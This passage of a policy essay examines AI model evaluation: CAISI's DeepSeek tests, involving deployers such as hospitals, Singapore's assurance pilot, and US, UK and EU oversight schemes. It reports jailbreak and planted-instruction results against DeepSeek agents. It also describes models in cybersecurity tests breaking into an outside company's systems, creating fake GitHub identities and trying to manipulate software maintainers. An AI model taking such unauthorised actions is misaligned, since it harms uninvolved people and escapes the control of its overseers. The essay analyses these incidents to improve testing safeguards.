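The ARC objection matters least. CAISI averaged scores across puzzles, while the public leaderboard combines them differently, so CAISI's 46% can't be compared with leaderboard scores. But CAISI used the same method for every model in its own table, so the gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 still holds.

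Brand and Lambert also argued that a simple agent program with a fixed budget underrates models that their developers trained to work in tools such as Claude Code. CAISI used one program so that its results would be comparable across models. Both are right, because a standard set-up is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, while tuning the set-up for each model is better for finding out what it can do at its best. Tuning would probably raise American scores too, so it isn't clear that it would help V4 catch up. Brand thinks the best open models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert thinks they are.

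CAISI compared V4's cost with only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, after excluding models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Comparing models of similar quality makes sense, but price per token is a poor filter because a model with a higher price per token can use fewer tokens to finish a task. A comparison with one model also can't show whether V4 is cheap compared with American models in general.

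CAISI's cost figures use the developers' list prices and cover only tasks that both V4 and GPT-5.4 mini solved. V4 cost more for new input ($1.74 per million tokens against $0.75) but less for output ($3.48 against $4.50) and far less for rereading stored text. GPT-5.4 mini might therefore be cheaper for a hospital that gives its chatbot a new set of long documents with every question, even though V4 was cheaper in most of CAISI's comparisons. DeepSeek's prices wouldn't apply if the hospital ran V4 on its own computers to keep patients' data in-house.

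### Other measures of the gap

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that CAISI's chart shows the American lead growing, while the private Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady lead. It suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. CAISI has chosen only Chinese models for its published reports, which gives some grounds for that suspicion, but other figures are not far from CAISI's. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

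Epoch AI's better-known figure is smaller, with the best open-weight models trailing the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This figure covers models from any country and a shorter period. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's scale, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same capability gap can therefore equal four months or more than eight, depending on how the analyst converts points into time. Models improve in jumps, and one strong release can immediately widen the gap in points without changing how long ago a rival reached a given level.

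The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind, probably between four and nine. That range is enough for an official who only needs to know whether they are close behind. CAISI's estimate is towards the upper end of the range and is a poor basis for a rule that depends on whether the gap is five months or eight.

### The 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, was much broader. It compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which covered security and censorship as well as ability. NIST announced that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material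 they were working on. That model also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in the announcement that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The report was more careful, and included caveats that a purchasing officer who read only Lutnick's statement would have missed. MeriTalk noted that CAISI described the findings as preliminary, said its measurements had known limitations, and warned that including a model did not mean it was better than any other "on any specific task or in general".

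The V4 report had no ministerial statement, and one of its main findings was that V4 cost less than a comparable American model on most benchmarks. In 2025 CAISI had found that an American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average. The finding in V4's favour is some evidence that CAISI's staff weren't simply looking for bad news about China. The V4 report was also narrower, covering only ability and cost. CAISI didn't publish anything about V4's security until July, when it used the model as a comparison for GLM-5.2.

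## Why include the organisations that deploy AI?

CAISI could run all nine of its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 without help from any organisation that uses the model. The results were enough to compare V4 with American models, but a hospital that wanted to use V4 in its chatbot would still have to find out how well the chatbot answers patients. There are several arguments for including deployers in public evaluations, and they support different roles for deployers.

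### What deployers know, control and decide

Deployers know what their users ask. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gets 1% of questions about appointments wrong and 10% of questions about medicines (these figures are invented). Testers who assume that 90% of questions are about appointments and the rest are about medicines will expect an overall error rate of 1.9%. If patients actually ask about medicines half the time, the rate is 5.5%, nearly three times the estimate, even if the testers measured both error rates perfectly. The hospital could have corrected their assumption by counting last month's questions.

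Deployers don't always have this knowledge in a form that testers can use. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), a report on a trial in Singapore, lists finding or generating suitable test data as a problem for 13 of the 17 applications. Changi General Hospital had records of individual patients, but these needed some new annotation before software could use them for marking.

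Deployers (or their vendors) also control the instructions, documents and filters that turn a model into a system. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to reach a system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations. Evaluators can rarely do that without the deployer's help, and leaving out a component can make the system look better or worse than it is. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, can weaken a model's safeguards, according to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The system may therefore be less safe than the model its developer tested. An overcautious filter, by contrast, can make a capable model useless. One measure for Changi Airport's chatbot was how often it refused questions it should have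 answered, which depends on what the airport wants it to answer.

Some errors matter much more than others, and deployers are often best placed to say which. A standard score for summaries may give every fact equal weight, so a summary of a colonoscopy report with 19 of 20 facts right would score 95%. But, as AI Verify Foundation points out, the summary may be worthless if the wrong fact is the number of polyps. A doctor would immediately see this problem, which a software engineer at a testing body might miss.

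For this reason, IMDA sets no universal pass mark. It tells organisations to choose their own before testing, so that they can't quietly lower it after seeing the score. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. A chatbot could therefore give 80 unsafe answers and still pass, but agencies must investigate even a single failure in high-stakes cases, such as harmful medical or legal advice. That second rule probably does more to protect the public than the pass mark does. (A deployer that sets its own pass mark also has a reason to set it low, which is one of the risks of including deployers.)

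Deployers hold the logs and incident records too. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 5,000 conversations, a test with a few hundred questions will probably miss it, but a hospital with 2,000 conversations a week will see it about every two and a half weeks. The developer may never hear about it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found developers don't know how people use their models unless deployers monitor this and share what they learn.

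Finally, deployers have to act on the results. A testing body without legal powers can only warn people about a fault, but the hospital can switch off its chatbot the same afternoon, replace an old leaflet or tell nurses to check certain answers. Deployers should therefore get the results quickly and in plain language, even if they know nothing useful about testing. A testing body can do this without letting them write any of the questions.

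### The framing trap

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that tests of a general-purpose model on its own can't adequately reveal the harm it will do. They use a term from Selbst's earlier work, the "framing trap", for the mistake of ignoring the people and institutions around an AI system.

Wang and colleagues contrast general-purpose models with older, single-purpose AI. A credit-scoring model does one task, so evaluators know what to measure and what kind of data the model will receive. They can compare its predictions with records of who repaid their loans, and another team can repeat the check. A general-purpose model can be used for many tasks, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning instead. Wang and colleagues consider the link between these abilities and real tasks "often quite tenuous".

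Making the tasks more realistic solves only part of the problem, because prompts and fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. The harm also depends on the setting. If a model gives a wrong dose, it may do no damage if a pharmacist reads it first, but it could be dangerous if it goes straight to a patient. Even a perfect standard test of the model would miss harms that come from using it in a particular setting.

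Wang and colleagues apply this to S.B. 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. They argue that this assessment leaves out how users, deployers and their procedures shape what happens.

The argument is weakest in this example, because the bill was mainly about catastrophes such as mass casualties from weapons. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen, it makes little difference how carefully a hospital has set up its chatbot, because the attacker will use another service or a downloaded copy. The danger in such a case comes from the model itself, whoever deploys it, and evaluators can't consult the attacker, who is the deployer whose plans matter most.

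Wang and colleagues largely accept this. They would allow rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, under three conditions:

- Rules about how people use AI would be impractical.
- The danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

They suggest that biological weapons might qualify, because models could help non-experts make known agents and help discover more lethal ones. But they add that an attacker still needs biological materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Testers of weapons risks therefore need to know about the world outside the model as well. They should get that knowledge from laboratories and suppliers of biological materials, because a bank or a hospital's web team would have little to add.

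For ordinary uses, the framing trap is a good reason to test systems as well as models. Model tests are still useful, though. CAISI's 2025 finding that a DeepSeek model was easy to jailbreak matters to every organisation that builds on that model, because each will have to deal with the weakness. Testing one model also takes much less work than testing thousands of systems built on it. IMDA treats the developer's own tests as one of several clues to how likely a problem is, which seems about right.

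Wang and colleagues also describe a legal problem that joint testing could reduce. Under EU law, a deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose can become its provider, with a provider's duties. Once somebody has fine-tuned a model and built it into a product, courts may struggle to work out whose change caused any harm. An evaluation that recorded how the model behaved before and after the hospital's changes would make this easier.

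### Singapore's pilot and Starter Kit

The most detailed public account of deployers taking part in tests comes from Singapore. The regulator IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. They paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms, about half of them based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places. The applications included a hospital's report summariser, a bank's email writer and an airport chatbot. Each application had to be live or intended to go live, and its tester had to come from outside the organisations that built or deployed it.

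Each deployer began by naming the risks that mattered most to it. Accuracy was the most common concern, followed by compliance with the rules of the deployer's industry and by content safety. Fourtitude, which makes a customer-service chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities, which a general safety test could easily miss.

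Testers then chose their methods, often more than one for each application:

| Method | Applications (out of 17) |
|---|---|
| Simulated unusual situations | 10 |
| Test data written for that application | 9 |
| Red-teaming | 7 |
| Ready-made benchmarks | 5 |

Ready-made benchmarks came last, and testers used them mostly for general risks such as toxic content. This supports the argument that deployers' real tasks differ from standard ones, although it could partly reflect the preferences of specialist firms that sell custom testing.

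The work at Changi General Hospital shows how a deployer's cooperation can help testers find the cause of an error. The hospital's application summarises medical reports and recommends when a patient should have the next check. The original plan was to compare its final output with an expert's answer. The testing firm, Softserve, added two tests. One compared the facts the model had extracted with the correct facts. The other ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see what it would recommend. If the final recommendation was wrong, testers could then tell whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guideline, faults that need different repairs.

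Many of the pairs needed a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, though a few needed hundreds. At 100 hours each, 17 evaluations would take one person about a year. A health regulator could therefore examine a sample of hospital systems this way, but not all of them. Most tests used only a few hundred cases, which is enough to find common faults but not rare ones.

The pilot shows that deployers and outside testers can work together on real applications within weeks, but not that this leads to better decisions. The organisers "sought no access" to the test results, and their report focuses on method, so readers can't tell how many deployers fixed, delayed or abandoned an application because of what the testers found. In addition, five of the 17 deployers were companies that had built products for business clients, so they were one step removed from the organisations that would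 use those products.

A stronger study would give the same application to two testing teams and let only one consult the deployer. Six months later, the organisers could check which team had predicted more of the failures that users encountered. In AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*, the pilot's participants made related requests, for standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system and for accreditation of testing firms.

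IMDA used the pilot's lessons in its Starter Kit. The draft covered four risks: false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks through prompts. Version 1.0 came out in January 2026, after more than 60 companies had commented, and added biased decisions as a fifth risk. The voluntary kit recommends testing the whole application first, and then its components if the result is poor. If no absolute pass mark makes sense, organisations can compare the application with human staff, similar products, the underlying model or an earlier version. The hospital could, for instance, require its chatbot to give patients correct information at least as often as its telephone staff do.

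IMDA has also tested a search assistant with Singapore Airlines and the testing firm Resaro to develop a method that others could reuse, according to Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*. Reusable methods matter to regulators because tests tailored to each deployer are hard to compare. If 50 hospitals each choose their own questions and pass marks, a health ministry will learn little from their scores. Singapore AISI lists comparability as an unsolved problem, along with the lack of good benchmarks for sectors such as healthcare.

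### Testing for American government buyers

In the United States, the main attempt to involve deployers is CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced on 18 March. GSA says federal staff can use the USAi programme to try out models before their agencies decide what to buy.

GSA said that under the agreement CAISI would help select and interpret benchmarks and support hands-on testing "within real federal workflows". The two agencies also plan to write guidelines and checklists for other parts of government, and NIST mentioned tools for measuring performance after an agency starts using a system. This could be useful because federal agencies do very different work. A model that summarises tax rules well may be poor at sorting veterans' medical claims.

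No results were public by early December 2026, including in the updates that NIST lists for the centre. The announcements also don't specify how much say agencies will have. GSA buys for the whole government, but the staff who will use the tools work at other agencies, and only they can say whether a test resembles their work.

GSA could test fairly easily whether involving deployers helps by ranking the same models twice, once on public benchmarks and once on tasks from an agency's own staff. If the two rankings matched, the agency's tasks would have added little to the choice of model. If they differed, GSA could let staff use the top model from each list for a few months and compare corrections, complaints and time saved.

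### The British regulators' schemes

Two British regulators have run schemes with companies. One is the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other financial firms. Its AI Live Testing scheme lets firms try out AI with real customers under controlled conditions (Retail Banker International, 2026). The FCA (2025) planned two cohorts of about five to ten firms each. Seven joined the first, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026). Eight more, including Barclays, UBS and Experian, began testing in April 2026. Their projects include support for investors, checks for money laundering and AI agents that make payments.

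Many of these firms are deployers in the full sense, because they use AI to serve their own customers. They also work with a regulator, the FCA, that has legal powers over them. This could make the scheme more effective than a voluntary pilot run by a research body, since the FCA can act on serious problems it finds, but it could also make firms more careful about what they reveal.

The second cohort is due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, the scheme provides little evidence beyond large banks' willingness to take part. The evaluation will be most informative if it reports how many firms changed or dropped a product, and whether customers who used the AI did better than similar customers who received the usual service. Live testing makes that comparison possible because a firm can randomly assign customers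 to the AI or the usual service.

The medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which companies and officials examine how AI medical devices fit existing rules. The pilot accepted four of 36 applications and the second phase seven of 51, according to Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026). The accepted products may therefore be better prepared than typical ones. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and included AI that takes clinical notes, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

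The Airlock is weaker evidence about deployers, because it works mainly with the companies that develop devices. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) describes one exception, an NHS England team that took a language-model tool through the programme. The tests were also less independent than Singapore's. The MHRA helped to frame the questions and advised on methods, but the participants did all the testing and analysis themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*.

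One lesson from the pilot nonetheless supports including hospitals. Digital Health's *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox* reports that the pilot showed that devices need monitoring after they reach the market, both for changes in performance and for users who rely on them too much. A developer may notice that its device has become less accurate, but will find it much harder to see that doctors on a busy ward have stopped checking the device's answers.

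The Airlock's findings have also fed into a national commission's work on future regulation. The scheme is still growing, and a new round for AI in mental health opened on 23 November 2026, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock*. The expansion shows that the regulator finds the scheme useful, but not that patients are safer.

### What 100 acne prescriptions can show

A pilot in Utah tests an AI while patients are using it. On 5 October 2026 the state began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, which limits how much harm a mistake is likely to do. A physician's oversight loosens in three stages:

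1. For the first 100 patients, the physician approves every prescription.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the physician reviews decisions afterwards.
3. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample.

If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the upper limit on the AI's error rate is still about 3%, with 95% confidence, by the 3 ÷ *n* rule for rare failures. At that rate, 3,000 out of 100,000 patients would get a bad prescription. One mistake in the first 100 would raise the limit to about 4.7%, while 500 correct prescriptions in a row would lower it to about 0.6%.

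The stages are much better at catching common faults than rare ones:

| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in 100 prescriptions | Chance of at least one error in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

Testers can easily overestimate what a run without failures proves. If a system fails on 0.01% of prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts has only a 63% chance of showing even one failure, and 99.99% confidence of seeing one would take about 92,000 prompts. A guest article in the Singapore pilot's report, written by the co-founder of a testing firm, wrongly said that about 10,000 prompts would give that level of confidence.

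These calculations assume that the physician spots every mistake. If the physician misses one in five, 100 approvals in a row are compatible with an error rate of about 3.7%. People who see a plausible suggestion first may also tend to agree with it. For some patients, it would be better for the physician to choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

An overall error rate can also hide problems in a small group. Some skin conditions look different on dark skin, so the AI might do worse for patients with dark skin. If only five of the first 100 patients had dark skin and all five got the right treatment, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 45%. The state could reduce this uncertainty by continuing to require a physician's approval for each group until enough of its members had used the service.

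Utah would also need a rule for moving between stages. Suppose the AI may move on if the physician rejects at most one of the first 100 prescriptions. An AI with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass about 91% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% would pass about 19% of the time. A stricter rule would stop more bad systems but also more good ones.

The weekly sample is instead meant to detect changes. If an update to the AI raised the error rate to 5%, a sample of 20 prescriptions would include at least one mistake about 64% of the time in the first week, and about 87% within two weeks. A test before launch could not detect this fault because the update would introduce it later.

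Stages of this size seem reasonable for acne creams, but a 3% error rate would be far too high for a chatbot that advises people with chest pain. A hospital would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row to be confident that the chatbot's error rate is below 0.1%. The Utah design can show that a state can supervise an AI prescriber step by step. To learn whether patients benefit, the state would also have to compare them with similar patients who saw a doctor, since doctors make mistakes too.

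### Monitoring after deployment

Most deployers don't have a physician checking every answer, so they need other ways to monitor a system in use. In March 2026 NIST published Rao and colleagues' report on this subject (NIST AI 800-4). It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The table applies them to the hospital's chatbot and adds who would probably hold the evidence.

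| Category | What the hospital would want to know | Who probably holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Are its answers as good as they were at launch? | Hospital staff who review the logs |
| Operations | Does it stay available when many people use it at once? | The vendor and its cloud company |
| Human factors | Do patients understand its advice and rely on it too much? | Patients and front-desk staff |
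| Security | Is anyone tricking it into unsafe answers? | The hospital, vendor and developer |
| Compliance | Does it follow privacy law and the hospital's rules? | The hospital's legal and records staff |
| Large-scale impacts | Do some groups of patients fare worse than others? | Many hospitals together |

The hospital appears in most rows, but it couldn't answer all six questions alone. A developer or testing body would have even more trouble, particularly with human factors. Human factors made up a larger share of the issues raised at the workshops than of the published research, which suggests that the people who run these systems worry about them more than the research reflects.

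The report also shows that organisations can't always use the records they hold. They may learn the correct answer late or never. If the chatbot tells a patient that a rash is harmless, the hospital might not learn for weeks whether that was true. Pop-up surveys are a poor substitute, because people tend to ignore them or respond only when they are unhappy. Staff may also use AI through personal accounts, which the hospital's logs don't capture.

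Privacy limits what a deployer can share. Logs may contain legally protected personal data, and removing names doesn't always make them anonymous, since times and other details can still identify someone. A testing body could avoid some of these problems by sending its questions to a hospital and receiving only totals, such as the number of wrong answers about children's medicines each month. It would then have to trust the hospital's count or send someone to check a sample on site.

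NIST AI 800-4 lists difficulties and open questions but doesn't test which kinds of monitoring reduce harm. It therefore supports the claim that deployers hold useful information more strongly than the claim that collecting this information would improve a regulator's decisions. Workshop participants also complained that organisations have little incentive to report incidents. For example, a hospital that reports a dangerous answer may face bad publicity or a lawsuit, while most of the benefit goes to other hospitals that use the same model.

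## What are the risks of including deployers, and how can they be limited?

A hospital that doesn't report a chatbot's dangerous answer may also want the chatbot to test well, because its managers chose it, paid for it and perhaps told the local newspaper about it. These managers can tell a testing body what patients ask, but their interest in a good result can bias the help they give. Deployers can distort a public evaluation in other ways, even when everyone involved is honest.

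### When the buyer wants a pass

Suppose a hospital's chatbot gets 24 of 300 test questions wrong, an error rate of 8%. Staff review the 24 failures and object that no patient would ask 15 of those questions. They may be right about some, but nobody looks for equally odd questions among the 276 the chatbot answered correctly. Removing the 15 leaves 9 errors in 285 questions, or about 3%. The simplest safeguard is to collect objections to the questions before anyone sees the answers.

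Testers can also allow for a bias more easily if they know about it. In an invented example, one in five hospital chatbots has a serious fault, and hospitals report a problem with 30% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. A report then raises the chance of a serious fault from 20% to about 43%, while no report lowers it only to about 16%. Testers can therefore take bad news from a deployer quite seriously, but they need to check good news.

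Some deployers want a model to do badly in an evaluation. A bank, for example, may be looking for a way out of a contract or planning to launch a rival product. A testing body should ask deployers about such contracts and plans, much as the European Commission has to consider the business ties of the experts it appoints.

### Volunteers and single sites

Suppose a testing body invites 200 hospitals to take part, 20 volunteer, and one of those has a serious fault. That is 5% of the volunteers, but the share among all 200 could be anywhere from 0.5% to 90.5%, because nobody has tested the other 180. The extremes are unlikely, but ruling them out requires assumptions about the hospitals that didn't volunteer, which may have smaller budgets and fewer technical staff. If the testers had instead picked 20 hospitals at random, all had agreed, and one had the fault, the range would be roughly 1%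 to 24%.

Volunteers can still show that a fault exists, and one example is enough to warn everyone else who uses the same model. To learn how common the fault is, a regulator with powers over hospitals could require a random sample of them to take part. A body without such powers can at least publish how many hospitals refused.

Results from one site may not apply to another. Suppose that chatbots built on the same model have an average error rate of 5%, and that the rate typically differs by about 3 percentage points from one hospital to another. A test with 1,000 questions at one hospital would estimate the average to within about 6 points. Splitting the 1,000 questions evenly among ten hospitals would narrow that to about 2.3 points, but ten hospitals would have to make time for testing.

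Testers can also put the failed questions to the underlying model without the hospital's instructions, leaflets and filter. If the model makes the same mistake on its own, other hospitals should check for it. If it doesn't, the cause is probably something the hospital or its vendor added.

### Leaks in both directions

A deployer that takes part may hand over confidential records and may see test questions that the testing body wants to keep private. If 50 organisations see a private test and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. Showing each organisation only the tasks that concern it would limit the damage. Testers could also vary the wording slightly for each organisation, so that they could trace a leaked copy to its source.

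The questions may also pass through a developer's servers, as happens in CAISI's tests of closed models, so the hospital's contract should forbid the developer from keeping them.

A dispute over a mathematics benchmark shows why such promises should be in writing. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, which the research group Epoch AI created, and the two agreed to keep the funding secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI is a developer, but a deployer with its own AI products could be in a similar position.

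The European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 contains a useful model for sharing confidential records. When a company faces a possible fine, the Commission can show unredacted documents to named lawyers and technical experts who work for the company but aren't its employees. It may require them to read some or all of the documents at its premises. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with the company, or another in the same market, during the investigation or the three years after it. A testing body could similarly let a hospital's doctors read private tasks on its premises, so that they can comment without taking copies away.

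Under the same regulation, people who voluntarily give the Commission documents for such a case agree that the company's side may get access to them. The Commission has to protect business secrets and can withhold a document in exceptional cases, but a vendor should still remove patients' details from chatbot logs before attaching them to a complaint.

### The cost to small organisations

Many of Singapore's pilot tests took 50 to 100 hours. A large hospital could spread 100 hours across a digital team. At a clinic whose only technician works 20 hours a week, the same work would take all of the technician's time for five weeks.

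Jam Kraprayoon, a senior researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, made a similar point about cyber defence in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien, June 2026). Kraprayoon observed that many of the organisations most in need of help, such as hospitals, have "tight budgets and lean security teams". Giving them a powerful model won't make them safer unless somebody also builds tools that fit their work, tests them in realistic conditions and helps install them.

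The same applies to testing. If the testing body expects deployers to cover their own costs, it will mostly hear from large banks and teaching hospitals, which worsens the problem with volunteers. It could pay for staff time, or let an association of small clinics send one person to represent them all. For infrastructure operators, Kraprayoon's colleague Christopher Covino suggests using the US national laboratories, which already have test facilities and relationships with the operators. A small water company could then contribute an engineer for a few days instead of building a test network.

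### Who is responsible when a shared test goes wrong

In August 2026 Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The testing firm, Irregular, had misconfigured the test and given the model internet access, according to The Information, as relayed by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The model then exploited a weakness in an outside service and made unauthorised changes. Irregular stressed that the set-up was at fault and that the model had not escaped from a secure environment.

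Nolan reports that a government tester, UK AISI, also had problems during its cybersecurity tests in July, when two models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. These included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and trying to manipulate the people who maintain software there. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards. It is now adding network controls and live monitoring.

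As far as is known, no deployer hosted either test. If a hospital had, there would have been one more party to blame, and patients might have lost their appointments. The best way to limit these risks is to agree in writing, before the test starts, who configures the network, who can stop the test, who tells anyone harmed and who pays. Testers should also use a copy of the system with invented patients wherever they can.

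It can become unclear who is responsible for the chatbot, even if nothing goes wrong. The hospital may assume that the government has approved it, while the testing body assumes that the hospital is still checking the answers. The testing body should therefore state in its results which version it tested and that the hospital remains responsible for using it safely.

### Seven forms of involvement

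Including deployers can range from a phone call to handing over the whole test. The table lists the options from least to most involvement.

| Form of involvement | What the testing body gains | What independence it gives up | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer is consulted on uses | A realistic list of tasks and costly mistakes | Very little, though the deployer may leave out awkward uses | Ask several deployers and some of their users |
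| Deployer files complaints | Leads on faults that appear only in use | Some control over priorities | Reproduce the fault before acting |
| Deployer supplies logs | Real questions and rare failures | Control over the evidence, if the deployer picks the extracts | Choose the dates or draw a random sample |
| Deployer helps write tasks | Questions and marking rules that fit the work | Some control over difficulty and secrecy | Let the deployer propose tasks, then select from them and add private ones |
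| Deployer hosts a test | A result for the whole system | Control over the set-up | Record the settings and compare them with normal use |
| Deployer gets early access | Problems found before wider release | A partner that may fear losing a valuable privilege | Publish the selection criteria and require reports of faults |
| Deployer runs the test itself | Frequent tests at low cost | Control over nearly every stage | Fix the plan in advance and re-mark a sample |

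These forms of involvement are easy to combine, and more involvement doesn't always produce better evidence. Testers may learn more about rare failures from a random sample of logs than from a test that the deployer hosts for a week.

A hospital that hosts a test and knows when the testers are coming could switch on a stricter filter for the week. Logs can reveal such a change. If the chatbot refuses 12% of questions during the test but 4% in the weeks before and after, probably either somebody changed the settings or the test questions were unusually sensitive. Including a few ordinary questions from the logs in the test would help to show which.

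When a deployer runs the whole test, a fairly small check can deter cheating. If the deployer has wrongly passed 5% of the answers, a testing body that re-marks 60 answers at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was wrongly passed. Re-marking won't reveal questions that the deployer never asked, so the testing body also needs to set the list of questions beforehand.

With early access, the partner's incentives are a bigger concern for the testing body than control of the test. A company that wants the next model early may hesitate to embarrass the developer or the officials who approved it.

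### Complaints about a model under EU law

In the EU, the legal right to complain about a model depends on who built the system. A downstream provider is the company that builds a model into a system and supplies that system under its own name. If a hospital buys a finished chatbot, it is the deployer and the vendor is the downstream provider. If the hospital's programmers build their own chatbot on someone else's model, it can be both.

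Under Article 89(2) of the AI Act, downstream providers can complain to the AI Office that the developer of a general-purpose model has broken the rules. They must explain what happened and which rule they think the developer broke. A deployer that only uses a finished system has no equivalent right to complain about the model's developer.

If a downstream provider's complaint led the European Commission to open proceedings for a possible fine, and the Commission later finds no grounds for a decision, its regulation also requires it to let the complainant comment before it closes the case. The Commission can reopen the case if it relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. Only the developer has the right to see the file, so the complainant may have to comment without knowing how the developer explained the fault.

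Deployers have no set role in an evaluation under Article 92. The rules mention only the Commission, the developer and independent experts. Officials could still ask a deployer, such as a hospital, for logs or advice, but they don't have to, and the hospital can't insist on being consulted.

A reasonable case for this design is that vendors usually know the model better than their customers do, and the AI Office would struggle to sort through complaints from every business with a chatbot. But vendors have mixed motives. One that depends on a developer for its only product may not report faults, while one that competes with the developer's own chatbot may complain too readily. The AI Office can check complaints by trying to reproduce the faults. To limit underreporting, hospitals could require vendors by contract to forward serious faults in the model to the AI Office or explain in writing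 why they haven't.

### Trusted partners in the United States

Under the White House's Executive Order 14409, developers can work with the government to choose organisations as "trusted partners", which get early access to covered frontier models. The stated purposes are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. For example, an electricity company could use a model to find weaknesses in its network before attackers have access to the same model.

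The order does not require partners to test the model or report what they find. It sets conditions on the government's own access, including protection against leaks by insiders, but none on partners' access. The framework that officials wrote afterwards may fill these gaps. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that models must stay in high-security environments during the government's review, with detailed logs of who uses them. But the framework is secret, and it isn't clear whether the same rules apply once partners get the model.

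A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* noted that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. The government began influencing the choice anyway. In June 2026, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers and let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

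In August it was still unclear who the partners would be or whether foreign governments could qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America. In October the Federation of American Scientists was still asking for published criteria based on what a partner does.

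No criteria for trusted partners appear to have followed by early December. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of their voluntary accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal covers hiring outside safety auditors, but it doesn't set out how a hospital could become a trusted partner.

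Officials have a fair reason to keep the list of partners private, because attackers could use it to find organisations that have a powerful hacking model. They have a much weaker reason to hide the selection criteria. The criteria could require a partner to operate an essential service, have staff who can repair the weaknesses the model finds, store the model securely and report serious faults. Officials could also reserve some places for small operators and provide technical help. If the criteria were public, a rejected hospital would know what to improve, although it couldn't use the order to challenge the decision in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

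Many small hospitals would benefit more from repairs to their software than from early access to the model. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to find software weaknesses and distribute repairs, which would help these hospitals without giving the model to more organisations.

### A say for the people affected

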